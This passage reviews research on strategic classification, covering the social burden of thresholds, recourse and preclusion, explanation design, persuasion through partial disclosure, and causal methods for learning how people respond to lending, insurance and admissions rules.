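Other researchers measure lost access without a causal benchmark. One such measure is social burden, the average cost qualified people must bear to be accepted. Calculating it requires only a definition of "qualified" and a model of costs. The average includes the cost facing qualified people who decide not to bear it and so are not accepted.

Milli and colleagues model an institution that accepts people whose estimated likelihood of success is above some threshold. If nobody responded to the rule, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5. Since people just below it will spend effort or money to get over it, the institution gains accuracy by setting a higher one. Once people respond, accuracy rises with the threshold up to some best point and then falls, while the burden on qualified people never falls as the threshold rises. Any accuracy the institution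 gains by going above 0.5 therefore adds to that burden. A regulator could require a threshold between 0.5 and the institution's best one, but this result doesn't establish which would be right.

The burden also falls unevenly. The difference between two groups' burdens, called the "social gap", widens as the threshold rises if the qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. In a set of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repay have lower scores than white borrowers who repay. Assuming each point of score is equally burdensome to gain, every increase in the threshold widened the gap. The gap also widens when two groups have identical features but one finds them more burdensome to change. If change is 1.5 times as burdensome for one group, the gap is half the other group's burden.

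Standard fairness tests can miss a gap in burden between groups. "Equality of opportunity" requires that a rule accept the same share of qualified people from each group. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) notes that a rule can meet this requirement and still leave a large gap in burden. The rule may refuse the same share of qualified people in two groups, while the people refused in one group are much further from being accepted.

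Hu and colleagues study who is accepted when raising a score costs one group more than another. In an invented example, a college's applicants are qualified if their original test score is at least 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1 to each of them. Raising a score costs members of group A 4 per unit, so they will raise it by up to 0.25. It costs members of group B 10 per unit, so they will raise it by up to 0.1. A pass mark of 0.75 would separate qualified from unqualified applicants perfectly in group A, and 0.6 would do so in group B, but the college can set only one. At 0.7, it accepts unqualified members of A who started between 0.45 and 0.5 and refuses qualified members of B who started between 0.5 and 0.6. Hu and colleagues prove, as their main result, that every sensible pass mark errs in these directions, and they extend the result to several features when costs are linear.

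Hu and colleagues show that subsidies intended as a remedy can leave both groups worse off. Suppose that the college most wants to avoid refusing qualified members of B, so it sets its mark at 0.6. A charity then halves group B's costs. Members of B can now raise their scores by 0.2, so the college moves its mark to 0.7. It accepts the same members of B as before, but those who started between 0.5 and 0.7 now spend more to get in, even at the lower price. Members of A face a higher mark with no help. Only the college gains, because it accepts fewer unqualified members of A.

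This result depends on the subsidy paying for manipulation. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies subsidies that lower the cost of genuine change but not of manipulation. More people then make the genuine change, and once the subsidy is large enough, increasing it narrows the difference between groups. Before subsidizing people's efforts to qualify, a regulator should therefore know whether they will use the money for genuine change or manipulation.

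The same distinction affects whether a stricter threshold is a harm. Milli and colleagues and Hu and colleagues treat people's qualifications as fixed. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) let people choose between manipulation and a more demanding improvement that is likely to raise their score further. A firm that expects these responses sets stricter thresholds, and more people choose to improve. They also find that a firm can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if it imposes a fairness requirement but ignores responses. In their simulations, based on credit-score statistics, a firm that anticipated responses could meet the same requirement and preserve the incentive. A higher burden may therefore be worthwhile if it leads to real improvement, though someone who lacks the means to improve is still shut out.

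### People whom nothing can get approved

Research on "recourse" studies what a refused person could change to get a different decision, and for some applicants no feasible change would be enough. If the hypothetical lender also scored the length of a person's credit history, a recent immigrant might fall so far short that no feasible amount of counselling or paying on time could make up the difference.

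Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, call such a decision a "fixed prediction" and offer a way to detect it. For each applicant, they construct the set of all feature values the person could reach through feasible actions, then query the model across that set. If every point results in a rejection, the applicant is precluded. The method works for discrete features, such as counts and yes-or-no answers. Using consumer-finance datasets, they show that models can shut people out in this way without anyone intending it.

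Corollary 3.3 would show no loss for these people, because their chance of selection is about zero under both the best rule and the causal weights. The model behind it also lets everyone change every feature without limit, so it includes nobody who is stuck.

The preclusion test is attractive to a regulator because it requires only access to the model and a defensible list of what people can change, not causal weights or repayment data. However, it is a minimum standard, because an applicant passes if any feasible action would win approval, even if that action is burdensome or only games the model.

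### Eligibility for help, and fairness rules that people can see

Being selected is not always good for a person. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, considers programmes that help some participants and harm others, such as subsidised credit-building. The ideal rule admits everyone the programme would help. Lost access can therefore also be judged by how selection would affect the applicant, instead of by what causes the outcome.

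Applicants in Bong's model can change their records to become eligible, but this does not change how much they would benefit. An announced cut-off therefore works like a lower one, and how much lower depends on how easily people can change their records. If this is equally easy for everyone, raising the cut-off by that amount restores the ideal. If it is easier for some groups than others, no single cut-off restores the ideal for all of them.

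Bong simulates three groups that make up 60%, 25% and 15% of applicants. By changing their records, members of these groups can overcome a shortfall of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35 respectively. The table gives averages over 200 runs in which the programme's effects had to be estimated. A group's loss is how far it falls short of its own ideal.

| Aim of the cut-off | Cut-off | Total benefit | Harm to participants | Benefit missed | Worst group's loss |
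| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No allowance for responses | 0 | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.168 |
| Greatest total benefit | 0.773 | 0.285 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| No harm to participants | 0.901 | 0.283 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off group | 0.625 | 0.277 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Separate cut-off for each group | varies | 0.297 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

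The safest common cut-off reduces the total benefit only slightly, but the loss falls on the group that finds it hardest to adjust its records. Its members get in only if they would benefit by at least 0.55, so people whom the programme would moderately help are excluded because others can adjust their records easily. Protecting the worst-off group reduces its loss by more than half compared with the safest cut-off, and gives up about 2% of the total benefit. Separate cut-offs do best on nearly every measure, though Bong notes that they may face legal restrictions. These results all assume pure gaming.

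A fairness requirement is part of the rule, so people may respond to it too. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask whether applicants should know which requirement a decision maker applies, such as equal acceptance rates for men and women. If they know, members of the advantaged group can exploit it, and the difference between groups can become larger than with no requirement at all, a "fairness reversal" that other researchers had already shown. Lv and colleagues prove that if applicants do not know, the decision maker accepts fewer qualified people and applicants in both groups spend more on adapting, because they misjudge what they need to do to be accepted.

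One compromise is to publish a list of possible requirements without revealing which one is in force. People apply repeatedly and learn from the results. In simulations on credit, income and diabetes data, this produced smaller differences in acceptance rates than full disclosure did, and accepted about as many qualified people or more.

The proposal is hard to apply to lending or admissions. The simulated applicants had up to forty attempts, but few people apply for a mortgage that many times. Lv and colleagues also prove that applicants eventually work out the true requirement. They then know what full disclosure would have told them, so the advantage should wear off. The simulations provide some evidence of this. The difference in acceptance rates rose from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after forty when applicants learned slowly, and was higher throughout when they learned fast.

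## When an explanation leads people to act against their own interest

Applicants can misjudge the scoring rule, just as they can misjudge a hidden fairness requirement. Lenders and insurers seldom publish exact weights. They usually give an explanation instead, such as a list of the factors that counted most. Someone who uses it as a guide can put more effort into a change than the change is worth, which leaves them worse off overall even if their outcome and their chance of selection both improve.

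In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo and colleagues study this problem using car insurance. A customer applies and gets a quote with an explanation. They may then make a change, such as fitting a device that records their driving, and apply again. This response is non-harmful if the premium falls by at least the cost of the change.

### A course that costs more than it saves

Suppose an insurer charges £1,000 to any driver who has not taken an advanced driving course. Taking the course lowers the premium by £100 for a driver with a recent claim and by £500 for a driver without one. Of the insurer's customers, 80% have taken the course and 75% have no recent claim, and the two are unrelated, so the average premium is £680. One customer, who has a recent claim and has not taken the course, pays £320 more than that average.

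The insurer explains the £320 with Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among the features behind it. The method starts from the average customer, fills in this customer's features one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. If the insurer first fills in that the customer has not taken a driving course, the expected premium rises from £680 to £1,000. If it fills in the claim first, the lack of a course raises the expected premium only from £920 to £1,000. The two effects, £320 and £80, average £200, so the explanation reads "no driving course: +£200".

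This divides the £320 correctly, but the customer takes it to mean the course would save her £200. The course costs her £150 in fees and time, so she expects to gain £50. Her premium falls by only £100, so she loses £50.

The figure also depends on what other customers have done. If only 20% of them had taken the course, the same calculation would give £50, although the course would still save her £100. She might then turn down a course worth taking. Vo and colleagues give an example in which a Shapley value changes from −3 to 12 because other people's data change, while the model and the person stay the same.

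### The no-exaggeration condition

Let g(x) be the true premium for a customer with features x, let f(x) be the premium according to the simplified model that the insurer gives as an explanation, and let x₀ be the customer's current features. Vo and colleagues prove that if the explanation is to be safe whatever a customer's costs, then

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x) for every x with g(x) < g(x₀)

The explanation must not exaggerate the saving from any change that truly lowers the premium. If it puts the saving at £200 when it is really £100, a customer for whom the change costs £150 will make the change and lose £50. The insurer does not know people's costs, so it cannot rule out such a customer.

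The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it does not cover changes that fail to lower the premium. Vo and colleagues show that the explanation is safe if the inequality holds for every possible change. That is slightly stricter than necessary, since it also forbids understating how much a change would raise the premium, which would not lead anyone to make that change. Their proofs support an exact version, in which the explanation must not overstate the saving from a change that lowers the premium or show a saving from one that doesn't.

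Many common explanations break this condition. A straight-line approximation assumes that a large change has the same effect per unit as a small one, so it overstates the saving when returns diminish. In an example from the paper, a customer's predicted risk is the square of a feature that starts at 5. Under the approximation, each unit by which she lowers the feature saves her 10. Lowering it costs her 9 per unit for the first three units, and the cost rises steeply after that. She therefore lowers it by three units, expecting to save 30 at a cost of 27, but she saves only 21 and loses 6 overall. If she had known the true model, she would have lowered it by half a unit and gained 0.25.

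The paper also includes a simulation of 100 people who received a more refined approximation that includes curvature, and 49% of them ended up worse off than if they had done nothing. This shows that the harm is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common the harm is, because the simulated costs almost cancel the curvature near the middle of the range, so people make very large changes. By the paper's formulas, a person who starts at 0.1 with a cost factor of 1.05 expects to gain 0.92, incurs a cost of 0.83 and actually gains less than 0.01.

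An insurer could satisfy the no-harm condition by telling every customer that nothing will lower their premium. That explanation would not mislead anyone into a change that harms them, but it would be useless. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it can be expected to improve a specific decision, and the insurer's explanation would have no value by that measure. A regulator would need a measure like this alongside the no-harm condition.

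### Recommending a change and stating its result

The insurer could instead tell the customer, "Take the course and your premium will be £900." She knows the course would cost her £150, sees that it would save £100, and declines. Vo and colleagues call this an action recommendation, which pairs a specific change with the prediction that would follow from it. They assume that people either follow the recommendation or stay as they are, whichever is better for them. Under that assumption, a recommendation can never harm anyone, even if the insurer picks it at random, provided the insurer honours the stated result.

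Vo and colleagues prove that decision makers can use recommendations to produce any non-harmful response that another explanation could, as long as people with the same features who get the same explanation respond in the same way. Suppose another explanation leads a group of such people to make a non-harmful change. The decision maker can instead recommend exactly that change and state its result. Everyone in the group will follow the recommendation because the change harms none of them.

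The assumption about similar responses is needed because a single recommendation allows only two responses, following it or changing nothing. Three people with the same record might respond to a simplified model in three different ways if they differ in how hard each change is for them. Vo and colleagues suggest asking people what they can change and how much they are willing to spend, then tailoring the recommendation to their answers. Offering several recommendations would also help, and *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) extends the approach to any number of them.

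However, a decision maker that knows people's costs can also find the change that is only just worth making. In the example with the squared feature, the insurer could recommend a full unit of change, which saves the customer 9 and costs her 9. She follows the recommendation because the model assumes that people accept when the saving equals the cost. The recommendation is non-harmful, but she gains nothing from it, while half a unit would have left her better off.

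Vo and colleagues also show how a decision maker can train its predictive model and its recommendations together:

1. Train a first model on past data, along with a recommendation policy that initially suggests no change.
2. Give people randomised recommendations, record who follows them, and train a second model to predict this.
3. Put the current model and recommendations into use and observe people's outcomes.
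4. Update both to reduce prediction error, using the second model to simulate how people will respond, and repeat from step 3.

In a simulation, this procedure reduced the scaled prediction error to 0.0002, compared with 0.0123 when everyone got the same recommendation and 0.0241 when the decision maker used a fixed formula for recommendations. Everyone followed the jointly trained recommendations and those from the fixed formula, but only 30% followed the common recommendation.

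These gains go to the decision maker. The procedure minimises prediction error, which it can do by steering people towards features that make their outcomes easier to predict. Full compliance shows that nobody expected to lose by following the advice, but people may have gained little. The procedure also needs a lot of data. Step 2 alone used a million simulated people.

### How much should people know?

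If decision makers fully disclosed their models, people could work out the value of any change for themselves. The usual objections are that people would game the rule and that competitors would copy the model without paying to develop it. Vo and colleagues add that full disclosure pushes decision makers towards simpler, less accurate models, and that few people could understand a model with billions of parameters.

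Partial disclosure lets the decision maker steer people for its own benefit. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that recommends an action without saying what decision will follow. In the paper's main example, the lender wants applicants to pay off existing debt whether or not they get the loan. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant and refusal −1, so turning a refusal into an approval is worth 2.

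Suppose that paying off debt costs an applicant 1, a changed decision is worth 2 to them, and paying has a 20% chance of changing the decision. In the other 80% of cases, the lender would approve or refuse the applicant regardless. An applicant with no further information does not pay, because the expected benefit is 0.4. If the lender reveals its rule, applicants pay in the 20% of cases where it helps. But the lender can get more applicants to pay by recommending payment in all of those cases and in a quarter of the others. Applicants know this policy, so when they receive the recommendation, they estimate a 50% chance that paying will help. The expected benefit then equals the cost, and they follow the advice. As a result, 40% of applicants pay, twice as many as under full disclosure, and half of those who pay gain nothing from it.

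Harris and colleagues write that applicants are "never worse off in expectation", which is true compared with getting no information, but applicants in this example do worse than they would under full disclosure. They gain 0.2 on average if they know the rule and nothing if they get only the recommendation. The difference can be far larger. By the paper's formulas, if paying costs 0.1 and helps in 4.75% of cases, the lender can get 95% of applicants to pay.

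In simulations based on 9,282 home-equity borrowers, the lender gained more from persuasion when applicants were less certain about the model, which gives such a lender a reason to keep them uncertain. Harris and colleagues defend persuasion by arguing that the actions decision makers want to encourage are usually good for society too, though they acknowledge that some decision makers could misuse it. Paying off debt may well benefit people even if it does not get them a loan. But if the lender had to state what decision would follow from paying, as in Vo and colleagues' recommendations, applicants could see when paying would not change the decision.

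An explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) let a decision maker publish a list of possible rules that must include the real one. They look for the list that makes its decisions most accurate, assuming that every change people make is gaming. In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people who start at 1.9 or above are qualified, and people will raise their scores by up to 1 point to be accepted. If the decision maker announces its pass mark of 2, everyone who starts at 1 or above raises their score to 2, and its decisions are right only 55% of the time.

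Now suppose the pass mark is 2, but people think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and only a 10% chance that it is 2. The decision maker lists both as possible marks. Unqualified people who respond stop at 1.8, because the last 0.2 points would take more effort than the extra 10% chance is worth. Qualified people go on to 2, so every decision is right. But the 45% of applicants who start between 0.9 and 1.8 make an average effort of 0.45 to reach 1.8, and all of them are rejected. The decision maker benefits from leaving their false belief uncorrected, and people learn nothing new from the list because they already considered both marks possible.

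Partial disclosure does not always lead people to waste effort. In another of the paper's examples, an unqualified person who is unsure of the rule makes no effort to change. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in this single-score setting, full disclosure leads to the fewest refusals of qualified people, whatever people believed beforehand. A regulator that cares most about those refusals therefore has a reason to favour full disclosure, even if it lets in more unqualified people.

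### Who loses most from a vague explanation

*The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) shows that vague explanations can hurt advantaged people more than disadvantaged people. In its model, people see the weights of the rule with random errors, and "naive" people take what they see at face value. One group can change its features more easily than the other. The errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so they do not affect the average rise in scores. However, they lead naive people to put effort into the wrong features, and the group that can change more easily wastes more effort because it makes larger changes.

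The table applies the paper's formula to its numerical example. Gains are averages after subtracting the cost of effort.

| Typical error in the weights (σ) | Gain, lower-cost group | Gain, higher-cost group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (full disclosure) | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| 0.67 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 1 | −0.375 | −0.125 |

The groups gain equally when σ is about 0.67, but by then the lower-cost group has lost about 90% of its gain and the higher-cost group about 80%. Avasarala and colleagues note that each group does best under full information. Few regulators would want to make the groups equal by confusing both. A regulator that looked only at scores would miss these losses, because the average rise in scores is the same in every row.

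People who allow for errors and rely partly on what they already believed respond more cautiously, so the difference between groups stays within limits however vague the explanation is. The difference is often smallest at an intermediate level of disclosure. Disclosure tends to narrow the difference in score gains if the group with higher costs knew less about the rule beforehand, and to widen it if the group with lower costs knew less, because that group can make more use of what it learns.

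In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) find that people who misjudge the weights in a firm's algorithm can help or harm the firm.

### What a regulator could require of an explanation

A regulator could require that any explanation offered as advice state a specific change and the score, price or decision that the person would get by making it. Importance scores could still appear, but not as a guide to what to change. This would prevent the insurance customer's mistake and stop the lender from persuading people to pay off debt for nothing. An auditor with access to the model could easily check compliance by entering the recommended changes for a sample of people and comparing the results with those stated in the explanations. The auditor would not need to know people's costs, their later outcomes or the causal weights.

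The decision maker would also have to honour the stated result long enough for people to act. An insurer can hold a quote for a few months, but a college with a fixed number of places can't promise admission to everyone who reaches a given score. Jabbari (2026) shows in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* that when many refused applicants follow advice on how to be accepted, the acceptance threshold can rise and some of them can be refused again. Jabbari proposes choosing who receives advice and what score each person should aim for. Personal targets can make the advice more reliable, but they are harder to reach. Where places are limited, an honest explanation would give applicants their chance of acceptance instead of a promise.

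A regulator could require the decision maker to offer several options, including small changes, to limit recommendations that are barely worth following. The decision maker would still choose the options, so an auditor would need to check whether it left out easier changes that would also have helped.

None of these requirements ensures that the advice improves the real outcome. The invented lender that penalises counselling could truthfully advise an applicant to give up counselling and make more payments on time. In the model, following this advice under the lender's best rule raises the applicant's score by 2.5 at a cost of 1.25. The advice is not exaggerated and is non-harmful by Vo and colleagues' definition, but following it lowers expected repayment by about half a unit. If the lender also scored the number of credit cards, it could accurately advise applicants to change that number,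 which would raise their scores without changing repayment.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, say such advice recommends "fooling the predictor". They propose recommending only actions that improve the person's real situation, and designing the predictor to stay accurate after people act, so that those who improve are also accepted. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) also designs the model and the advice together, and finds that doing so substantially reduces the incentive to game the model and improves accuracy. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) finds that advice to refused applicants can lead a population to improve instead of cheat, but its model assumes that the institutions giving advice also try to detect cheating.

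Vo and colleagues' test on German credit data cannot show whether their recommendations lead to real improvement. They fitted a regression to 1,000 borrowers and used it to simulate repayment after people changed their features, so they treated every feature that predicted repayment as a cause of repayment. König and colleagues' guarantee depends on correct causal knowledge, which an auditor cannot get by querying the lender's model.

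## What must be known about cause and effect, and by whom

Causal knowledge has to come from evidence about people, and some requirements depend on more of it than others. The table shows what each party needs to know in the model of Vo and colleagues.

| Task | Who does it | What they must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the rule that serves the decision maker best | Decision maker | α + γv, as a single vector |
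| Meet the requirement on outcomes | Decision maker | The direction of v |
| Check that the decision maker meets it | Regulator | The direction of v |
| Check the bound on lost selection chances | Regulator | θ*, and also EEᵀ, γ and the spread of baselines |

Vo and colleagues mention only θ* for the last task, but the bound also includes the extra score people gain by responding, which depends on E and γ. Less must be known about outcomes, because the direction of v is enough.

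A regulator may also want the causal weights, θ*, for fairness. Suppose two applicants have the same causal features and can change them equally easily, but one finds it easier to change features that have no effect on the outcome. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, prove that the causal weights give these applicants the same score. Under other weights, the difference between their scores can grow without limit as the number of irrelevant features rises.

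### Why past data are not enough

Miller and colleagues prove that any dependable method of designing rules that reward improvement can also be used to work out what causes what. Their theorem covers any procedure that takes as input the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, and the cost to people of each possible change. The procedure must return a rule that raises the average outcome, or report failure if none exists.

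Suppose the software company that scores open-source contributions has such a procedure but doesn't know whether contributions cause skill or skill causes contributions. It can give the procedure an imaginary hiring problem in which skill is the outcome and people can change only their contributions, at no cost. If contributions cause skill, some rule that rewards contributions will raise skill, so the procedure must return a rule. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions doesn't affect skill, so the procedure must report failure. The result therefore shows the company which one causes the other. By running one such test for each linked pair of variables, the company can turn a diagram that shows only which variables are linked into a full causal diagram.

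The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. Miller and colleagues show that this holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The assumption fails if, for example, a cause makes the effect more variable without changing its average.

Past data generally can't settle the direction of every causal link, so they can't support a procedure of this kind without further assumptions. A single lender might still improve its applicants by luck, for instance because it has always rewarded on-time payments. But a regulator has to tell which rules improve applicants and which don't. Miller and colleagues stress that experiments can supply what past data lack, so their theorem isn't an impossibility result.

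They prove a similar result about costs. Several papers, including *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, assume that changes which make a person more likely to succeed take effort and that all other changes are free. In a linear model, anyone who could write down such a cost function could tell which features cause the outcome, and in which direction, by checking the cost of raising and lowering each feature in turn. Calculating social burden with these costs therefore requires causal knowledge, although it seemed not to.

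### Learning from people's responses

An ordinary regression of past outcomes on past features estimates the causal weights correctly only if nothing hidden affects both. In the earlier lending example, the hidden background leads to a weight of −0.2 for counselling instead of +0.4, and collecting more data doesn't help. In a simulation by Harris and colleagues, SAT scores had no effect on college grades, but ordinary regression produced an estimate of about 0.05 grade points for every 100 SAT points.

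Harris and colleagues chose the causal weights in that simulated college, zero for the SAT and 0.5 for school grades. Their regression on the records of 1,000 real students gave 0.15 grade points per 100 SAT points, but they set this to zero for simplicity, citing other research and conceding that the choice may be contentious. Vo and colleagues reuse the simulated college and describe its weights as inferred from real data. Simulations with these weights can show whether a method recovers them, but they are not evidence that the SAT has no effect.

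A decision maker can learn more than past data can show by changing its rule and watching how people respond. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) treats each published rule as an experiment. To find the rule that improves outcomes most, the decision maker first publishes no rule and then rewards one feature at a time. If the invented lender could see everyone's repayment, it would find that a weight of one on counselling alone raises average repayment by 1.6 and a weight of one on payments alone raises it by 0.9, which are the two entries of v. With d features, the method takes d + 1 rounds, and the lender doesn't need to know E or θ*. It can run the rounds at the same time on separate groups of applicants. If it cannot suspend its current rule, it can add each weight to that rule instead.

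This works even if people's effort changes things that the decision maker never sees. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a car insurer can see whether a customer has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Holding a licence lowers expected accident costs by one unit, because riders understand how motorcyclists behave. But learning to ride makes the customer more reckless, which raises expected costs by two units. If the insurer weights each feature it can see by its causal effect, it rewards the licence and its customers have more accidents. The rule that improves outcomes most gives the licence a negative weight, and the insurer would discover this by rewarding the licence and tracking accidents.

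The example shows a limit to Bechavod and colleagues' finding that the causal weights harm no group. Their finding holds if the decision maker sees every feature that both affects the outcome and changes with people's effort. If an important feature is hidden, v is safer to use because it includes all of a rule's effects on the outcome.

Shavit and colleagues can recover θ* itself only if all the features that affect the outcome are visible. An ordinary regression is then unbiased, but it may still be very imprecise if two features nearly always move together. Rewarding only one of them makes them move together less. Their method is therefore to estimate how people respond, calculate which rule would produce the most informative data, publish that rule and run the regression on the resulting data.

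Harris and colleagues allow for a hidden background that affects both features and outcomes, as long as people can't change it. They use the published rule as an instrumental variable, which must meet three conditions:

- It changes people's features.
- It affects the outcome only through those features.
- It is unrelated to people's hidden background.

A rule meets the last condition if the decision maker chooses it without regard to who is applying. In the first stage of the method, the lender regresses applicants' features on the published weights and finds that each unit of weight moves counselling by 4 and payments by 1. In the second stage, it regresses repayment on the published weights, which gives (1.6, 0.9). Dividing each of these numbers by its first-stage counterpart gives θ* = (0.4, 0.9). Stronger responses would multiply the results of both stages by the same number, so the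 lender doesn't need to know γ. The method still works if applicants differ in how their effort converts into features, because it needs only the average.

The same calculation can use records of past rules, but only if those rules changed for reasons unrelated to the applicants. A lender that tightened its rule whenever a recession brought in weaker applicants would violate the third condition. The second condition fails in the motorcycle example, because the rule also affects accidents through the customer's hidden recklessness. The second stage still estimates v correctly in that case, and only the final division gives a wrong result. So v is easier to learn than θ*, and it is enough to meet the requirement on outcomes.

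### When only selected people have outcomes

Both of these methods need outcomes for everyone, but a lender sees repayment only from the people it accepts. When it puts more weight on counselling, it accepts more people who sought counselling, and their hidden backgrounds are worse. The rule is therefore related to background among its borrowers, so the third condition fails even if the lender chose its weights at random.

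A lender's wrong estimate of v could seriously mislead its regulator. When the lender that penalises counselling regresses its borrowers' repayment on its published weights, it gets α + γv = (−1.4, 1.4) instead of v. If it reported this vector to the regulator as v, its best rule would pass the requirement with a cosine of one, even though the rule is harmful. Dividing the vector by (4, 1) to estimate θ* would give (−0.35, 1.4), which would make counselling appear harmful.

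Vo and colleagues confirm the problem by adding selection to Harris and colleagues' original simulation. The instrumental-variable estimate converges on the true value when the college keeps outcomes for a random quarter of students, but on a wrong value when it keeps them only for the quarter with the highest scores.

Their remedy is to change the rule in a way that leaves the selected group alone. If the lender selects people by rank and everyone responds equally, multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes people's effort but not their order. The people accepted have the same mix of hidden backgrounds in both rounds, so that mix cancels out when the lender compares them. By the paper's Theorem 3.4,

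change in average outcome = (change in average features)ᵀθ*

where both averages are over the people selected. Each pair of rules gives one equation, and a lender with two features needs two pairs that point in different directions.

The invented lender, with γ = 1, might publish the following pairs.

| First rule | Scaled copy | Change in average features | Change in average repayment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
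| (0.3, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1.2, 0.2) | 0.66 |
| (0.1, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.52 |

Writing the causal weights as p for counselling and q for payments, the two equations are

1.2p + 0.2q = 0.66
0.4p + 0.4q = 0.52

The second gives p + q = 1.3, and substituting this into the first gives p = 0.4 and q = 0.9, the true causal weights.

Vo and colleagues note that the method can also estimate v directly. The lender replaces the change in features with the change in weights, so the equations become 0.3p + 0.2q = 0.66 and 0.1p + 0.4q = 0.52. The solution is now (1.6, 0.9), which is v, though in general it is γv, which has the same direction. A regulator could repeat this calculation using only the published weights and the average outcome under each rule.

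A third pair would test the assumptions. Doubling (0.2, 0.3) should raise repayment by 0.59 and shift average features by (0.8, 0.3). If the results are clearly different, something in the model is wrong. The lender should also assign applicants to the rules at random during the same period, because a recession between rounds would look like an effect of the rule.

The lender can estimate v with a manageable amount of data if it makes large changes to its weights. If borrowers' prior quality has a standard deviation of one and 1,000 borrowers face each of the four rules, the standard errors for v are about 0.20 for counselling and 0.14 for payments. If the lender raised its weights by only 10% instead of doubling them, it would need about a hundred times as many borrowers for the same precision.

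Vo and colleagues test the method on their simulated college, with 1,000 applicants in each round. As the rounds accumulate, the estimates approach the true weights, while ordinary regression and the instrumental-variable method both settle on wrong values. The error of the instrumental-variable method grows as the college admits a smaller share of applicants, while the new method is about as accurate at every level of selection. These simulations satisfy the method's main assumptions. When the authors let people respond unequally, the method became less accurate, though still no worse than the older ones. (If several colleges choose from the same applicants, they must also coordinate their rules.)

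A deeper problem is that the method relies on applicants valuing the score itself. Someone who cares only about getting the loan has no reason to work harder when all the weights double, since the same effort earns the same place in the ranking. If applicants are like this, both rounds would look alike and the lender would learn nothing by comparing them.

The method therefore suits decisions in which selection depends on rank but a higher score also brings a separate benefit, such as a bigger scholarship. That benefit must not affect the outcome directly, which rules out many natural choices. For example, a lower interest rate would motivate borrowers but also make a loan easier to repay.

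### Evidence that doesn't require new rules

A lender can learn how people respond without publishing a series of experimental rules. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* does this with the personalised recommendations discussed earlier. The lender sees applicants' features when they first apply, offers several possible changes to anyone it refuses, and sees what they do before reapplying. A lender that publishes its rule in advance sees only people's features after they have responded, so two applicants with different starting points can look identical.

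The lender can learn something from each choice about how burdensome the applicant finds change. Suppose someone's current features give them a 20% chance of approval. The lender offers a change of one unit that would raise the chance to 50%, and a change of three units that would raise it to 70%. If approval is worth 1 to the applicant and they choose the smaller change, the burden of each unit must be less than 0.3, or they would have stayed as they were. It must also be more than 0.1, or they would have chosen the larger change. From many such choices, the lender can estimate how this burden varies between people and predict how they would respond to a different rule. In simulations with 1,000 to 11,000 people, the estimates approached the true values as the number of people grew.

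However, the method assumes that nothing hidden affects both features and outcomes. A regulator could use it to predict that people would attend more counselling under a new rule, but not to find out whether counselling would help them repay. It gives the part of v that describes people's responses, but the regulator would have to find θ* some other way.

Vo and colleagues point out that a decision maker that already knows θ* doesn't need scaled rules. It can estimate EEᵀ by regressing applicants' features on the published weights, then multiply that estimate by θ*. Selection isn't a problem for this regression, because the lender sees the features of everyone who applies. A regulator could therefore pay for a trial that offers free counselling to randomly chosen borrowers and compares their repayment with that of others. This seems a good approach when only one or two features are in doubt.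 One weakness is that people who attend counselling to raise a score may get less out of it than people who accept a free offer.

All of these calculations also assume that people report their features truthfully. Suppose half of the extra counselling sessions that people report never took place. In the scaled-rule example, repayment would then rise by only 0.42 and 0.44, and the estimated weight of counselling would be 0.2 instead of 0.4. The lower weight correctly measures what happens when a lender rewards *reported* counselling, but it understates the effect of counselling itself. The direct estimate of v would account for the false reports automatically. A regulator that had both weights could infer that about half the reported change was false.

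### Trying rules on real people

Most of these methods require a decision maker to publish rules before it knows whether they are good. Some applicants will respond to a rule that turns out to be harmful, and others will miss a loan they would have got under a different rule. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that people may see randomly chosen rules as unfair, and suggest keeping the rules close to a reasonable one.

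A lender can impose a large change in its weights on a few applicants or a small change on many. Under the paper's error bound, a lender that halves the spread of its weights may need up to sixteen times as many applicants to get the same precision. That bound is cautious, and the usual formula for instrumental variables implies four times as many.

Shavit and colleagues worry that a borrower may change their finances to suit a temporary rule, then be worse off when the rule changes. They suggest that experiments are safe only where people receive just one decision, as in college admissions, or don't expect the rule to last. They reason that people make an effort only if the decision they'll receive makes it worthwhile. This is too optimistic when places are limited, because applicants may have to make an effort just to keep their rank. A student who spends a year preparing for the wrong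 test also loses that year, even if they never apply to college again.

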